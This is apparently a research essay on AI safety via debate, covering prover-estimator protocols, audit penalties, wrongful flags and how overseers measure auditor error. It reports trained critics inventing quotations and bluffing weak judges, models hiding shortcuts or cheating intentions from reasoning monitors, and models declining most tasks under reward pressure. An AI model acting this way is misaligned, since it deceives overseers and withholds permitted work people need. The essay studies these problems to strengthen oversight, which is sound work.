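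Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to find the false subclaim. The estimator can instead give the conclusion a probability near zero and each subclaim 99%. These probabilities are consistent because one false subclaim in 100 leaves each with a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion with none. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

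In the earlier RSA-2048 example, the honest debater could likewise say that one of the two ranges must contain a factor without knowing which. The debater who built the argument now has the burden of finding an error in it.

The proof assumes that the two debaters know roughly the same things. In a discussion of the protocol, Irving said that a much stronger prover could steer the argument in ways the estimator couldn't answer. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim the prover offers at once. The example with 100 subclaims illustrates the idea, but a practical debate would use a few subclaims per round and more rounds.

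### Stable and unstable arguments

The estimator can use the same tactic against a true conclusion. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion follows from them. The estimator again gives the conclusion a probability near zero and each subclaim 99%. The prover can correctly object that 99% is too low, but the estimator is off by only one percentage point on whichever subclaim the prover picks. A dishonest estimator can therefore deny the whole conclusion and face only a very small penalty.

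To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover to use a stable argument, meaning one in which small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the conclusion. They measure this with a number, ρ. If the chance of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of error on the conclusion must be at most ρ × ε. (This is the definition in a July 2026 revision, which corrected a mistake in the original theorem.)

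Their example is a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, at least a quarter of those (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, whether there are 99 studies or 9,900. By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100.

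Stability also explains why wrongful flags increase with length. An auditor who misjudges 0.5% of studies will get the majority wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the mistakes fall in the worst possible pattern. For a 100-step proof, the corresponding limit is 50%, and independent mistakes would produce the 39% calculated earlier. Length increases the risk when every step must be right, because each added step can fail. But a long argument with many independent supports may be quite safe.

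The protocol rejects a true claim if every argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. A false claim still loses on average, so they describe stability as a condition for the protocol to be useful, not for it to be safe. The prover needs only one stable argument for its claim, and training should teach it to use that one.

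In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post that explains the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence behind them. The construction uses majority votes to combine unreliable claims into a reliable argument. It requires someone to know that the evidence is independent, because ten studies that all use the same faulty data provide closer to one study's worth of evidence than to ten.

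Mathematical proofs are clearly vulnerable, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep prover-estimator debate for less exact claims. This would protect many proofs, but it wouldn't help with a long informal argument about, for example, why a company failed.

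### The dispute over excluded arguments

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, commented on the forum post. She praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, asked why, and whether she had perhaps always thought that obfuscation threatened only the ability of true claims to win.

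Anyone can stop false claims from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem posed in 2020 was to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look like them, and Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples.

Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the post had already said that the paper didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. In response, Irving called for more experiments with human debaters and for question sets designed to provoke obfuscation, because later studies had mostly been too small to detect obfuscation.

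So the two sides agree that the protocol doesn't protect some honest arguments, but it is unclear how many. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But when another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step.

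Pfau offered a less obvious test. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't, and they debate whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps doesn't show whether it is the textbook's proof. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like.

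A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to think that the restriction is hard to avoid. In its protocol, an argument that is too sensitive to small errors loses at once. If a debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, the opponent picks one of the 66 at random. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those papers must fail to support it, so the opponent has about a one in four chance of picking a bad one. If the debater claims only 50 of 99, a single bad paper would reverse the result. The opponent would have to check all 50, so the rules let it object to the argument instead.

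The designers choose the limit on sensitivity, and a looser limit makes false answers harder to catch. With three levels of subclaims and a ρ of 4, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false answer. With a ρ of 99, the guarantee falls to about 1 in 970,000, which is no better than searching the entire argument. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it has access only to human judgments and not to the process that produces them. Progress would therefore require a further assumption, perhaps about the debaters' abilities or how human judgment works.

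### Exclusion by rule and exclusion by penalty

A rule against sensitive arguments and a severe penalty can both leave a judge without a 400-step proof. The rule excludes the proof because of its structure, before anyone has decided whether its steps are correct, so even a perfect auditor would not save it. A severe penalty still allows the proof, and it would be worth offering if the auditor were perfect. But the auditor makes mistakes, and the debater withholds the proof because a mistaken flag would take away too much reward.

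The rule also applies equally to honest and dishonest arguments with the same structure, but a penalty may not. With w at 20% in the running example, some penalties deter sound complex arguments while leaving obfuscated ones worth making.

An overseer can see how often the rule blocks debaters by counting the questions on which they found no argument that satisfied it. The overseer can't count the arguments a penalty deters in the same way, because debaters replace them with short claims that contain little for audits to flag.

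The two approaches can also lead an honest debater to opposite choices about how much evidence to cite. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and the debater can cite all 66 or only 50, which is still a majority. Under a rule that limits ρ to 4, it has to cite all 66, because ρ is then just under 4, whereas citing 50 gives a ρ of 50. But suppose an auditor has a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each cited paper, independently, and flags the whole argument if it rejects any. Citing all 66 then raises the chance of a wrongful flag from 22% to 28%, so the penalty favours leaving out 16 papers, even though they would give the judge more reason to believe the conclusion. If the auditor flagged the argument only after rejecting enough papers to overturn the majority, citing all 66 would reduce the chance from 22% to almost zero.

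## How trained models respond to penalties and mistaken judges

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains debaters with rare audits and severe penalties, so there is no direct evidence on whether debaters would drop sound arguments to avoid mistaken flags. Agarwal and colleagues proposed random reviews but did not use them in their experiments. The indirect evidence comes from some experiments that offered models a safe option and penalised only real failures, and others that exposed models to mistaken judges but offered no safe option.

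### Retreat to a safe option

Agarwal and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to solve programming problems. The model could submit a program or decline. In one run, a program that passed the tests earned 1, a program that failed earned 0, and declining earned 0.1. By the end of training, the model declined 97.5% of the validation problems, which it had not trained on, and solved 1.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, it declined all 400.

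Wrongful flags can't explain this result, because no auditor took part in the run and the rewards came from running each program against tests. The model wasn't penalized for a failed program, so by trying, it gave up only the 0.1 reward it could have had for declining.

Was declining the best-paid choice? Kalai and colleagues, whose scoring rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* took off 9 points for a mistake at a 90% confidence threshold, give a general formula: for a threshold of t, a wrong answer should lose t / (1 − t). If declining earns a small reward a, and a wrong answer loses L, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds

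(L + a) / (1 + L).

In the programming run, L was 0 and a was 0.1, so the model should have submitted a program whenever it had more than a 10% chance of passing. It probably had a much better chance than that on many validation problems. Another version of the same model, when Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt every one, passed 42%, which would have earned 0.42 per problem under these rewards. The model that declined almost everything earned about 0.11. (LiveCodeBench was harder. The untrained model failed about 85% of those problems, so declining them all cost little reward.)

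The training method may explain why the model overshot. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and training compared each answer's reward with the group's average. In the standard version of this method, which Gupta and Joshi set out, the difference is then divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose seven answers are programs that fail, and in the eighth the model declines to solve the problem. The rewards are seven zeros and one 0.1, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives the eighth answer a score of about 2.6. A passing program would get the same score if the other seven failed. On a very hard problem, training therefore encourages declining as strongly as it would encourage a correct solution.

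Easier problems discourage declining, but less strongly than hard problems encourage it. If four programs pass, three fail and one answer declines, declining gets a score of about −0.8. A model trained on many problems it can't solve could learn to decline in general before it learns which problems it can solve. This inference rests only on the formula, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test it.

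They also ran the experiment only once, and other rewards gave different results. Their main method trains an auditor alongside the model and switches between eight sets of rewards during training. Declining earned at least 0.1 in all eight, but the model did not collapse into declining. On the validation problems, the share of its answers that were failing programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, and it still attempted more than half of LiveCodeBench. A small reward for declining can be enough to cause this collapse, but it doesn't always do so.

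Auditors can also stop looking for bugs. In another run, with fixed rewards, the auditor had to write a test that would expose a bug or else decline. It gained 1 for exposing a bug, but it could lose 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test. Partway through training, it was declining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of correct programs, which made inspection less rewarding. The model being audited earned 0.1 for a failing program that the auditor missed, the same as for declining, so it had little reason to be cautious. At the end of that run, 59.8% of its answers were still failing programs.

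### Why a larger penalty may not make up for fewer audits

Dividing by the spread of rewards also causes trouble for Becker's argument that an overseer can audit less often and penalise more. Suppose a debater writes eight arguments on the same question. A win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. Four arguments win and four lose, and then an audit flags one of the losing arguments. The scores that training uses would be:

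| Penalty for the flag | Flagged argument | Each winning argument | Each other losing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.50 | +0.21 |
| 100 | −2.65 | +0.39 | +0.36 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the push against the flagged argument, but it almost eliminates the difference between winning and losing for the other seven. If the overseer halves the number of audits and doubles an already large penalty, the expected penalty pF stays the same but the deterrent effect roughly halves.

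Some methods avoid this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the spread. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) used such a method to train debaters on mathematics problems. With this method, Becker's exchange holds on average, but a penalty of 100 gives the flagged argument a score of about −88, whereas wins and losses normally produce scores between −1 and 1.

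Such shocks would also be rare. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in each training step, or about 51,000 over about 100 steps. If an overseer audited 1% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of sound arguments, the 512 audits would produce only about 26 wrongful flags, or one every four steps, even if every argument were sound. Each flag would discourage everything in the argument, including its topic and phrasing as well as its length. Developers often limit how far a single step can change a model, which would make the shocks safer but weaken severe penalties again.

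The penalty window assumes that debaters end up doing whatever earns the most reward on average. When audits are rare, the result of a real training run might depend as much on luck and the details of the training method as on average reward, so chilling might not appear even at penalties above the window.

### Critics that defeat correct solutions

Mistaken verdicts were common in some debate experiments, but severe penalties were not. In the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a weaker model judged every solution, and a solution that received the worst verdict earned its author no reward.

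In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost all problems, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Many of the solutions the critic defeated must have been correct, since the model could already solve nearly two thirds of the problems when training began. If 65% of solutions were correct and the critic won a hypothetical 95% of the time, the judge must have rejected at least 92% of the correct ones.

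Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. This stabilised training but stopped critics from explaining subtle errors properly, even when a longer explanation might have helped the judge. They think training by debate will lead critics to fool the judge unless something restricts the players.

With the limits in place, the critic learned to point out steps that the solution really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbling sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

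One version of the instructions told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. The critic learned the same behaviour under both because the reward was the same. An overseer who mistakenly penalises long arguments therefore can't expect to cancel the effect by telling debaters to be thorough.

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the author reply improved the judge's verdicts, although the author also began using capitals and accusations.

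Solution accuracy nevertheless held up. With the normal judge and the word limits, it peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when training without a critic and 77.3% when training on the true answers. It then stayed near its peak, whereas accuracy without a critic declined. Even when Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the solutions improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

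### Rising accuracy despite wrongful rejections

Kenton and colleagues scored the judge with a single number that combines wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. Wells and colleagues tracked wrongful rejections separately. In their version of debate, a proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The debaters were two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

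After about 50 training steps in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts got much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution looked correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Replacing the judge with a copy of the debaters' own model slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

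The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. Wells and colleagues suggest that it still had a reason to give the best solution it could, even though the judge would probably reject it. This explanation holds as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones. Suppose the judge at first rejects 10% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and later rejects 90% and 97%. A correct solution's advantage shrinks from 50 percentage points to 7, so the proposer learns more slowly, but it still learns to give correct solutions.

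The result comes from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues warn that they put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, and that Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 550 words. That limit also allowed critiques several times longer than the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues permitted, which may help explain why the critics did so much damage. Carro and colleagues still say that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is an open challenge.

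These experiments resemble Png's model, in which people choose only between honesty and an offence. The proposer had to offer a solution, so a mistaken judge could make honesty less rewarding but could not make silence attractive. Chilling needs both mistaken punishment and a safer alternative, and each experiment had at most one of them:

| Experiment | Mistaken punishment of correct work | Safe option | Result |
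|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | None | "I don't know" | The model declined a third of hard problems when a wrong answer lost 10 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, run without an auditor | None | Declining, for 0.1 | The model declined almost everything |
| Kenton and colleagues | Some | None | Accuracy held up |
| Wells and colleagues | Frequent by the end | None | Accuracy rose |

The accuracy figures also can't show whether debaters made worse arguments, because both teams scored only the final answer. A proposer that replaced a complete proof with a sketch and kept the same answer would get the same score. Kenton and colleagues report that their solver still relied on shortcuts late in training, and note that it could have reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

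One of their side experiments suggests that restricting the form of an argument can do harm. They had the solver, working without a critic, write its solution in numbered steps of limited length, hoping that short steps would be easier for the judge to check. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than it did without the restriction, then fell quickly. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Penalties might make a debater brief in a different way, so the experiment points to a possible harm but does not measure how much penalties discourage complex arguments.

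### When critics help the judge

Critics don't always increase wrongful rejections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model defends its own answer unopposed. They tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge, three on programming problems and two on visual logic puzzles.

Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs. Judges in those pairs accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make a program fail.

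The other two pairs showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judges stopped checking for themselves. Elasky and colleagues examined the correct verdicts in one pair and found that the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the rest of the correct verdicts reached with a critic, the judge mostly summarised what the debaters had claimed.

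These critics were not trained to win and were free to agree with the answer, which is probably the main difference from the experiments in which wrongful rejections rose sharply. A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution has the same incentive to attack correct solutions as wrong ones. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the experiment can't show what would happen if training rewarded the critics.

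An auditor who reads the debate before checking an argument could make the same mistake as the judges who stopped checking. If the auditor trusts a confident critic who raises spurious objections, the auditor will wrongly flag the argument, and the debater who made it will receive the audit penalty as well as losing the debate. An overseer could reduce this risk by asking the auditor to examine the argument before reading the critique.

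Rhetoric can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI-written debates about detective stories and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

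Extra length had the largest estimated effect, about 11 points, but the samples were too small to establish an effect for any single tactic. The figures may overstate what an ordinary debater could achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

If judges favour longer arguments, the benefit of complexity, b, is larger, and debaters can tolerate more wrongful flags before they switch to short claims. But the same preference would reward padding and long obfuscated arguments. Writing more could then help a debater with the judge but hurt them with the auditor, so the net effect would depend on how often audits happen.

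### Errors that debaters can avoid

Whether mistaken audits change what debaters write also depends on the kind of mistake. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to avoid a systematic error by changing that feature, but it can't avoid a random one.

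The effect of random errors depends on J, the rate at which the checker rejects wrong answers minus the rate at which it rejects correct ones. For an audit, J is d − w, the gap in Png's condition. With d at 60% and w at 5%, J is 0.55, compared with 1 for a perfect audit, so random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction. If training only subtracts the average reward, learning should take a little under twice as long as with a perfect audit.

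Several experiments that Gupta and Joshi collected are consistent with this. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. In another, researchers corrected a checker's natural tendency to reject correct answers, and the trained model's score rose only from 51.8 to 54.5.

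A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of its rewards, which gives a J of 0.4 and should only have slowed its learning. When the amount of training is fixed, random errors can also lower a model's final accuracy because it learns more slowly. The two kinds of error are not always equally harmful, even at the same J. When Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 if most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 if most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with accurate rewards.

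Systematic errors can do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit the error. The damage depended on how much the word increased an answer's reward and how often the model already used it.

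That experiment concerned wrongful acceptances, but a model can learn to avoid wrongful rejections by the same process. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of those were rejected because of their language, format or notation. If a checker accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2", a model that sometimes writes each will learn to write "0.5", which does no harm because the two answers mean the same thing.

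Length is probably an avoidable trigger of this kind, though none of these experiments tested it. If auditors reject long sound arguments more often than short claims, a debater can lower its risk by writing less. Models can adjust how much they write in response to reward. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, critiques grew when length helped the critic win, and a modest deduction for extra words kept them short. Models also write short answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

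Unlike a change of notation, a shorter argument may withhold evidence that the judge needs.

The "python" experiment also suggests that a small risk will have no effect. The model ignored a trigger that offered too little advantage, so a debater should likewise ignore the safety of short claims while long arguments still earn more on average, which they do up to the top of the penalty window.

An overseer who knows only J can't tell whether an auditor wrongly flags long arguments more often than short ones. Suppose one auditor wrongly flags 10% of all sound arguments, whatever their length. Another flags 1% of short sound arguments and 19% of long ones, and debaters start out making equal numbers of each. If both auditors detect flawed arguments equally often, they start with the same J. But only the second gives debaters a reason to write shorter arguments. As debaters do so, the second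 auditor's average rate of wrongful flags falls and its J rises, so the audit appears to become more accurate while the long arguments disappear.

### Leaving out what the auditor penalises

A debater can also keep its conclusion and stop mentioning whatever attracts penalties. Google saw something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering.

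Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts rather than to stop taking them. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would therefore overstate the training's success.

A deliberate experiment at OpenAI had a similar result. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, and the model learned to hide that intention but kept cheating.

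In debate, if an auditor flags step 212 of a sound argument, the debater may similarly learn to leave that step out. The argument still depends on the step, but an auditor who checks only what the debater wrote would find nothing to object to. This would be worse than ordinary brevity because the remaining steps might look complete. The comparison is loose, since Google's model was hiding real shortcuts and its notes were not written to persuade anyone. The debater would be hiding correct reasoning from a judge who needs it.

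Debate has a safeguard that the Google run lacked, an opponent that gains by pointing out gaps. Critics trained by Kenton and colleagues often did this, and the judge found it convincing. If a debater that omits step 212 usually loses, omitting the step isn't safe, and a small risk of a wrongful flag won't make it safe. The safeguard is weaker when the opponent also faces penalties, because it may object only vaguely to avoid being flagged itself.

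## Measuring wrongful flags and detecting lost arguments

The overseer can't estimate w, the chance that an audit flags a sound argument, from ordinary audits. When an auditor flags an argument on a question nobody else can settle, the overseer doesn't know whether the flag was deserved. To estimate w, the overseer can mix in arguments already known to be sound, without telling the auditor which they are, and count how many the auditor flags.

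### How many audits an estimate needs

Suppose the auditor checks 60 arguments known to be sound and flags none. If the wrongful flag rate w were 5%, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and it would be lower for any higher w. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that w is below about 5%. In general, n audits of sound arguments without a flag give a 95% upper limit on w of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

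The table also shows the largest penalty that does not discourage sound complex arguments if w is at its upper limit. This calculation uses p = 1% and b = 0.1, as in the running example.

| Known-sound arguments audited | Flagged | Estimate of w | Upper limit on w (95% confidence) | Maximum penalty at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 25.9% | 39 |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 205 |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 12.4% | 81 |
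| 300 | 15 | 5% | 7.6% | 132 |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1,006 |

An estimate of 5% from 60 audits is much weaker evidence than it looks. Even a good auditor, with a true wrongful-flag rate (w) of 2%, would flag at least one of 60 sound arguments about 70% of the time. The overseer would need a larger sample to show that w is low.

Each band of length or difficulty needs its own sample. If 50 of the 60 arguments are short and ten are long, finding no wrongful flags shows only that w is below 26% for the long ones. Auditing 60 arguments in each of five bands would take 300 audits. There would still be up to a 23% chance that at least one of the five limits was wrong, and reducing this to 5% would take about 90 audits per band.

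The arguments should also answer different questions. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. If audits behave similarly, auditing eight arguments on each of eight questions gives about as much information as 14 independent audits. Even if none of the 64 arguments were wrongly flagged, we could then conclude only that w is below about 20%.

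### Finding arguments that are known to be sound

Machine-checked proofs are an obvious source of correct arguments, but an auditor of debates reads ordinary language, so the overseer needs informal versions. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write each proof as numbered sentences and pair every sentence with a step in Lean. If the Lean version compiled, a second model checked whether the sentences expressed the same mathematics. The collection has 6,370 proofs that passed both checks.

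The second check matters because correct code can accompany a bad explanation. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a contest in which people submitted proofs in several formats. Some of the Lean submissions contained commands that let an author assume a result or skip a proof. Even among the Lean submissions without such commands, human evaluators judged only 49% of the accompanying informal proofs correct. An overseer who treated all of these informal proofs as sound would count many deserved flags as wrongful and overestimate w.

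Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a small test of the kind an overseer would need. They gave Claude Opus 5 a sample of their proofs without the labels and asked it to find the first error in each. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, which puts w at an estimated 1.9%, with an upper limit of about 9%. They were testing the labels rather than the judge, so the disputed proof may have been mislabelled.

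Machine checks can also reveal mistakes that auditors share. On at least two of the 100 correct proofs in the *LeanPRM* benchmark, all four commercial models tested marked a sound step as wrong. An overseer who checked one of these models by asking the other three would have missed the error.

Experts can also supply arguments known to be sound, at greater expense. *LeanSide* (2026) evaluates a system that checks proofs written in ordinary language by translating them into Lean. Experts judged 56 of the proofs from its user studies fully correct. The system marked 11 of these as containing an error and four as incomplete, so it wrongly rejected 15, or 27%. That is above the limit on w in the running example, which is 25% even for an audit that catches every flaw.

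### Why the estimate is probably too low

Arguments that a computer or an expert can certify may be easier to audit than the arguments debate is meant to judge. In the *LeanPRM* collection, 94% of the proofs for Lean-Workbook problems were correct, compared with 25% for NuminaMath problems selected as hard. As a result, Lean-Workbook supplied three quarters of the certified proofs, while the hard NuminaMath problems supplied about a fifth.

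Suppose an auditor wrongly flags 2% of sound arguments on easier problems and 20% on hard ones. If a fifth of the sound arguments in a sample are about hard problems, the measured w will be 5.6%. But if debaters mostly argue about hard problems, the true w is close to 20%.

Separate difficulty bands correct only part of this bias, because even in the hard band, the certified proofs are the ones that a model managed to write in a form Lean accepted. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns that a failed formal proof may reflect gaps in what the formal tools cover, not bad mathematics. In *LeanPRM*, when Lean rejected a step for reasons that a model classed as problems with the formal version, Claude Opus 5 judged the informal step sound in 77% to 93% of cases, depending on the kind of problem. Many sound arguments therefore never receive a certificate,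 and an auditor might also find those arguments harder to follow.

The certified proofs are also unusually tidy, with one sentence for each formal step. Lean also can't certify arguments about questions such as why a company failed. For these, an overseer could ask experts to spend far longer on a few cases than an audit normally allows, but would then have to trust the experts.

A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. An auditor that flags 20% of certified arguments probably flags at least that share of harder ones, but an auditor that flags no certified arguments may still flag many harder ones. The trend across length bands gives some indication of how it will handle longer arguments. An auditor that flags 1% of ten-step proofs, 4% of 50-step proofs and 12% of 100-step proofs is unlikely to do better at 400 steps.

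### Repeating the measurement during training

An estimate made before training describes only how the auditor treats the arguments debaters were making then. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, one verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 when a stronger model wrote them.

These figures concern the detection rate d, not w. In the running example, with w at 5% and a penalty of 100, such a fall would undo the deterrent:

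| Detection rate (d) | Value of a sound complex argument | Value of an obfuscated argument | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.05 | −0.28 | 48 to 200 |
| 17% | 0.05 | 0.23 | None |

The overseer would see no change in w, even though obfuscated arguments had become the debater's best choice. The overseer therefore needs to measure both rates repeatedly. To measure d, it can plant arguments with known flaws, which should be ones the current debater might plausibly produce.

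Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training, so a real training run might show a smaller fall. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly for checkers that compare answers with a reference. They describe a related case in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. A strong judge showed no such trend.

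Whether w will rise or fall is less clear. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, verifiers accepted correct answers slightly more often when a stronger model had written them, which would lower w. But they rejected more correct answers on harder problems, which stronger debaters will probably take on.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For debate, this means asking the current debater to write new proofs with paired Lean steps and auditing the ones that pass. Old proofs by another model would show only how the auditor treats that model's style. The planted audits should not affect anyone's reward, since otherwise wrongful flags made during the measurement would penalize sound arguments. If the debater has already stopped making long arguments, the overseer will have to request some to fill the long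 band.

### Comparing debaters trained with and without the penalty

Even a good estimate of w doesn't show what debaters have stopped saying. Argument length doesn't show it either, because a shorter argument may have lost only padding.

A better test is to train two copies of the same debater, one with the penalty and one without, and try both on hard questions whose answers the overseer knows but the judge doesn't. The overseer can then compare four things:

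- **Coverage:** how often the debater commits to an argument specific enough to check.
- **Abstention:** how often it declines to answer.
- **Hedging:** how often it answers but makes its supporting claims so vague that no evidence could refute them.
- **Accuracy:** how many of its committed arguments are sound.

Here are some invented results for 1,000 questions:

| Debater | Committed arguments | Sound | Flawed | Accuracy |
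|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Penalty, mostly useful caution | 680 | 580 | 100 | 85% |
| Penalty, indiscriminate retreat | 680 | 408 | 272 | 60% |
| Penalty, severe chilling | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% |

The second and third debaters have the same coverage, but one gave up 20 sound arguments to avoid 300 flawed ones, while the other gave up 192 to avoid 128. The last debater has the best accuracy but lost the most sound arguments. Accuracy among committed arguments is therefore a poor measure of chilling. The number of sound arguments lost is a better measure, especially on questions that need a long argument.

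Averages can also hide losses on particular questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained on their own majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The overseer should therefore compare the two debaters question by question.

A debater deterred from making a complex argument may still give the right answer, so the overseer also has to check whether the argument it does make is sound and whether the judge can reach the right verdict from it.

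Training a third copy could show whether wrongful flags caused the loss. If the training questions have machine-checkable proofs, the overseer can cancel every flag on a sound argument during this training. If the third copy keeps the arguments that the ordinary penalised copy lost, wrongful flags were responsible. If it loses them too, the more likely cause is the penalty for honest mistakes or a quirk of the training method. Each version needs several training runs, since a single run might differ by chance.

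### Forcing a debater to answer

An easier test needs only the trained model. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether their programming model declined tasks it would have failed or just declined a lot. They used the model from their main method, which still attempted many tasks, rather than the one that declined almost everything. They changed its output probabilities so that it could not produce the marker for declining a task and had to write a program every time.

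| | Failed, among tasks it had declined | Failed, among all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Validation tasks | 86% | 58% |
| LiveCodeBench | 99% | 85% |

The model mostly declined tasks it would have failed. It withheld about one working program for every six failures it avoided on the validation tasks, and about one for every 99 on LiveCodeBench.

As reported earlier, 28.6% of the model's validation answers were failing programs when it was free to decline. If forcing it to answer didn't change how it handled the tasks it already attempted, it must have declined roughly a third of the tasks. It would then have withheld working programs on about 5% of all tasks, or one in nine of the working programs it could have produced.

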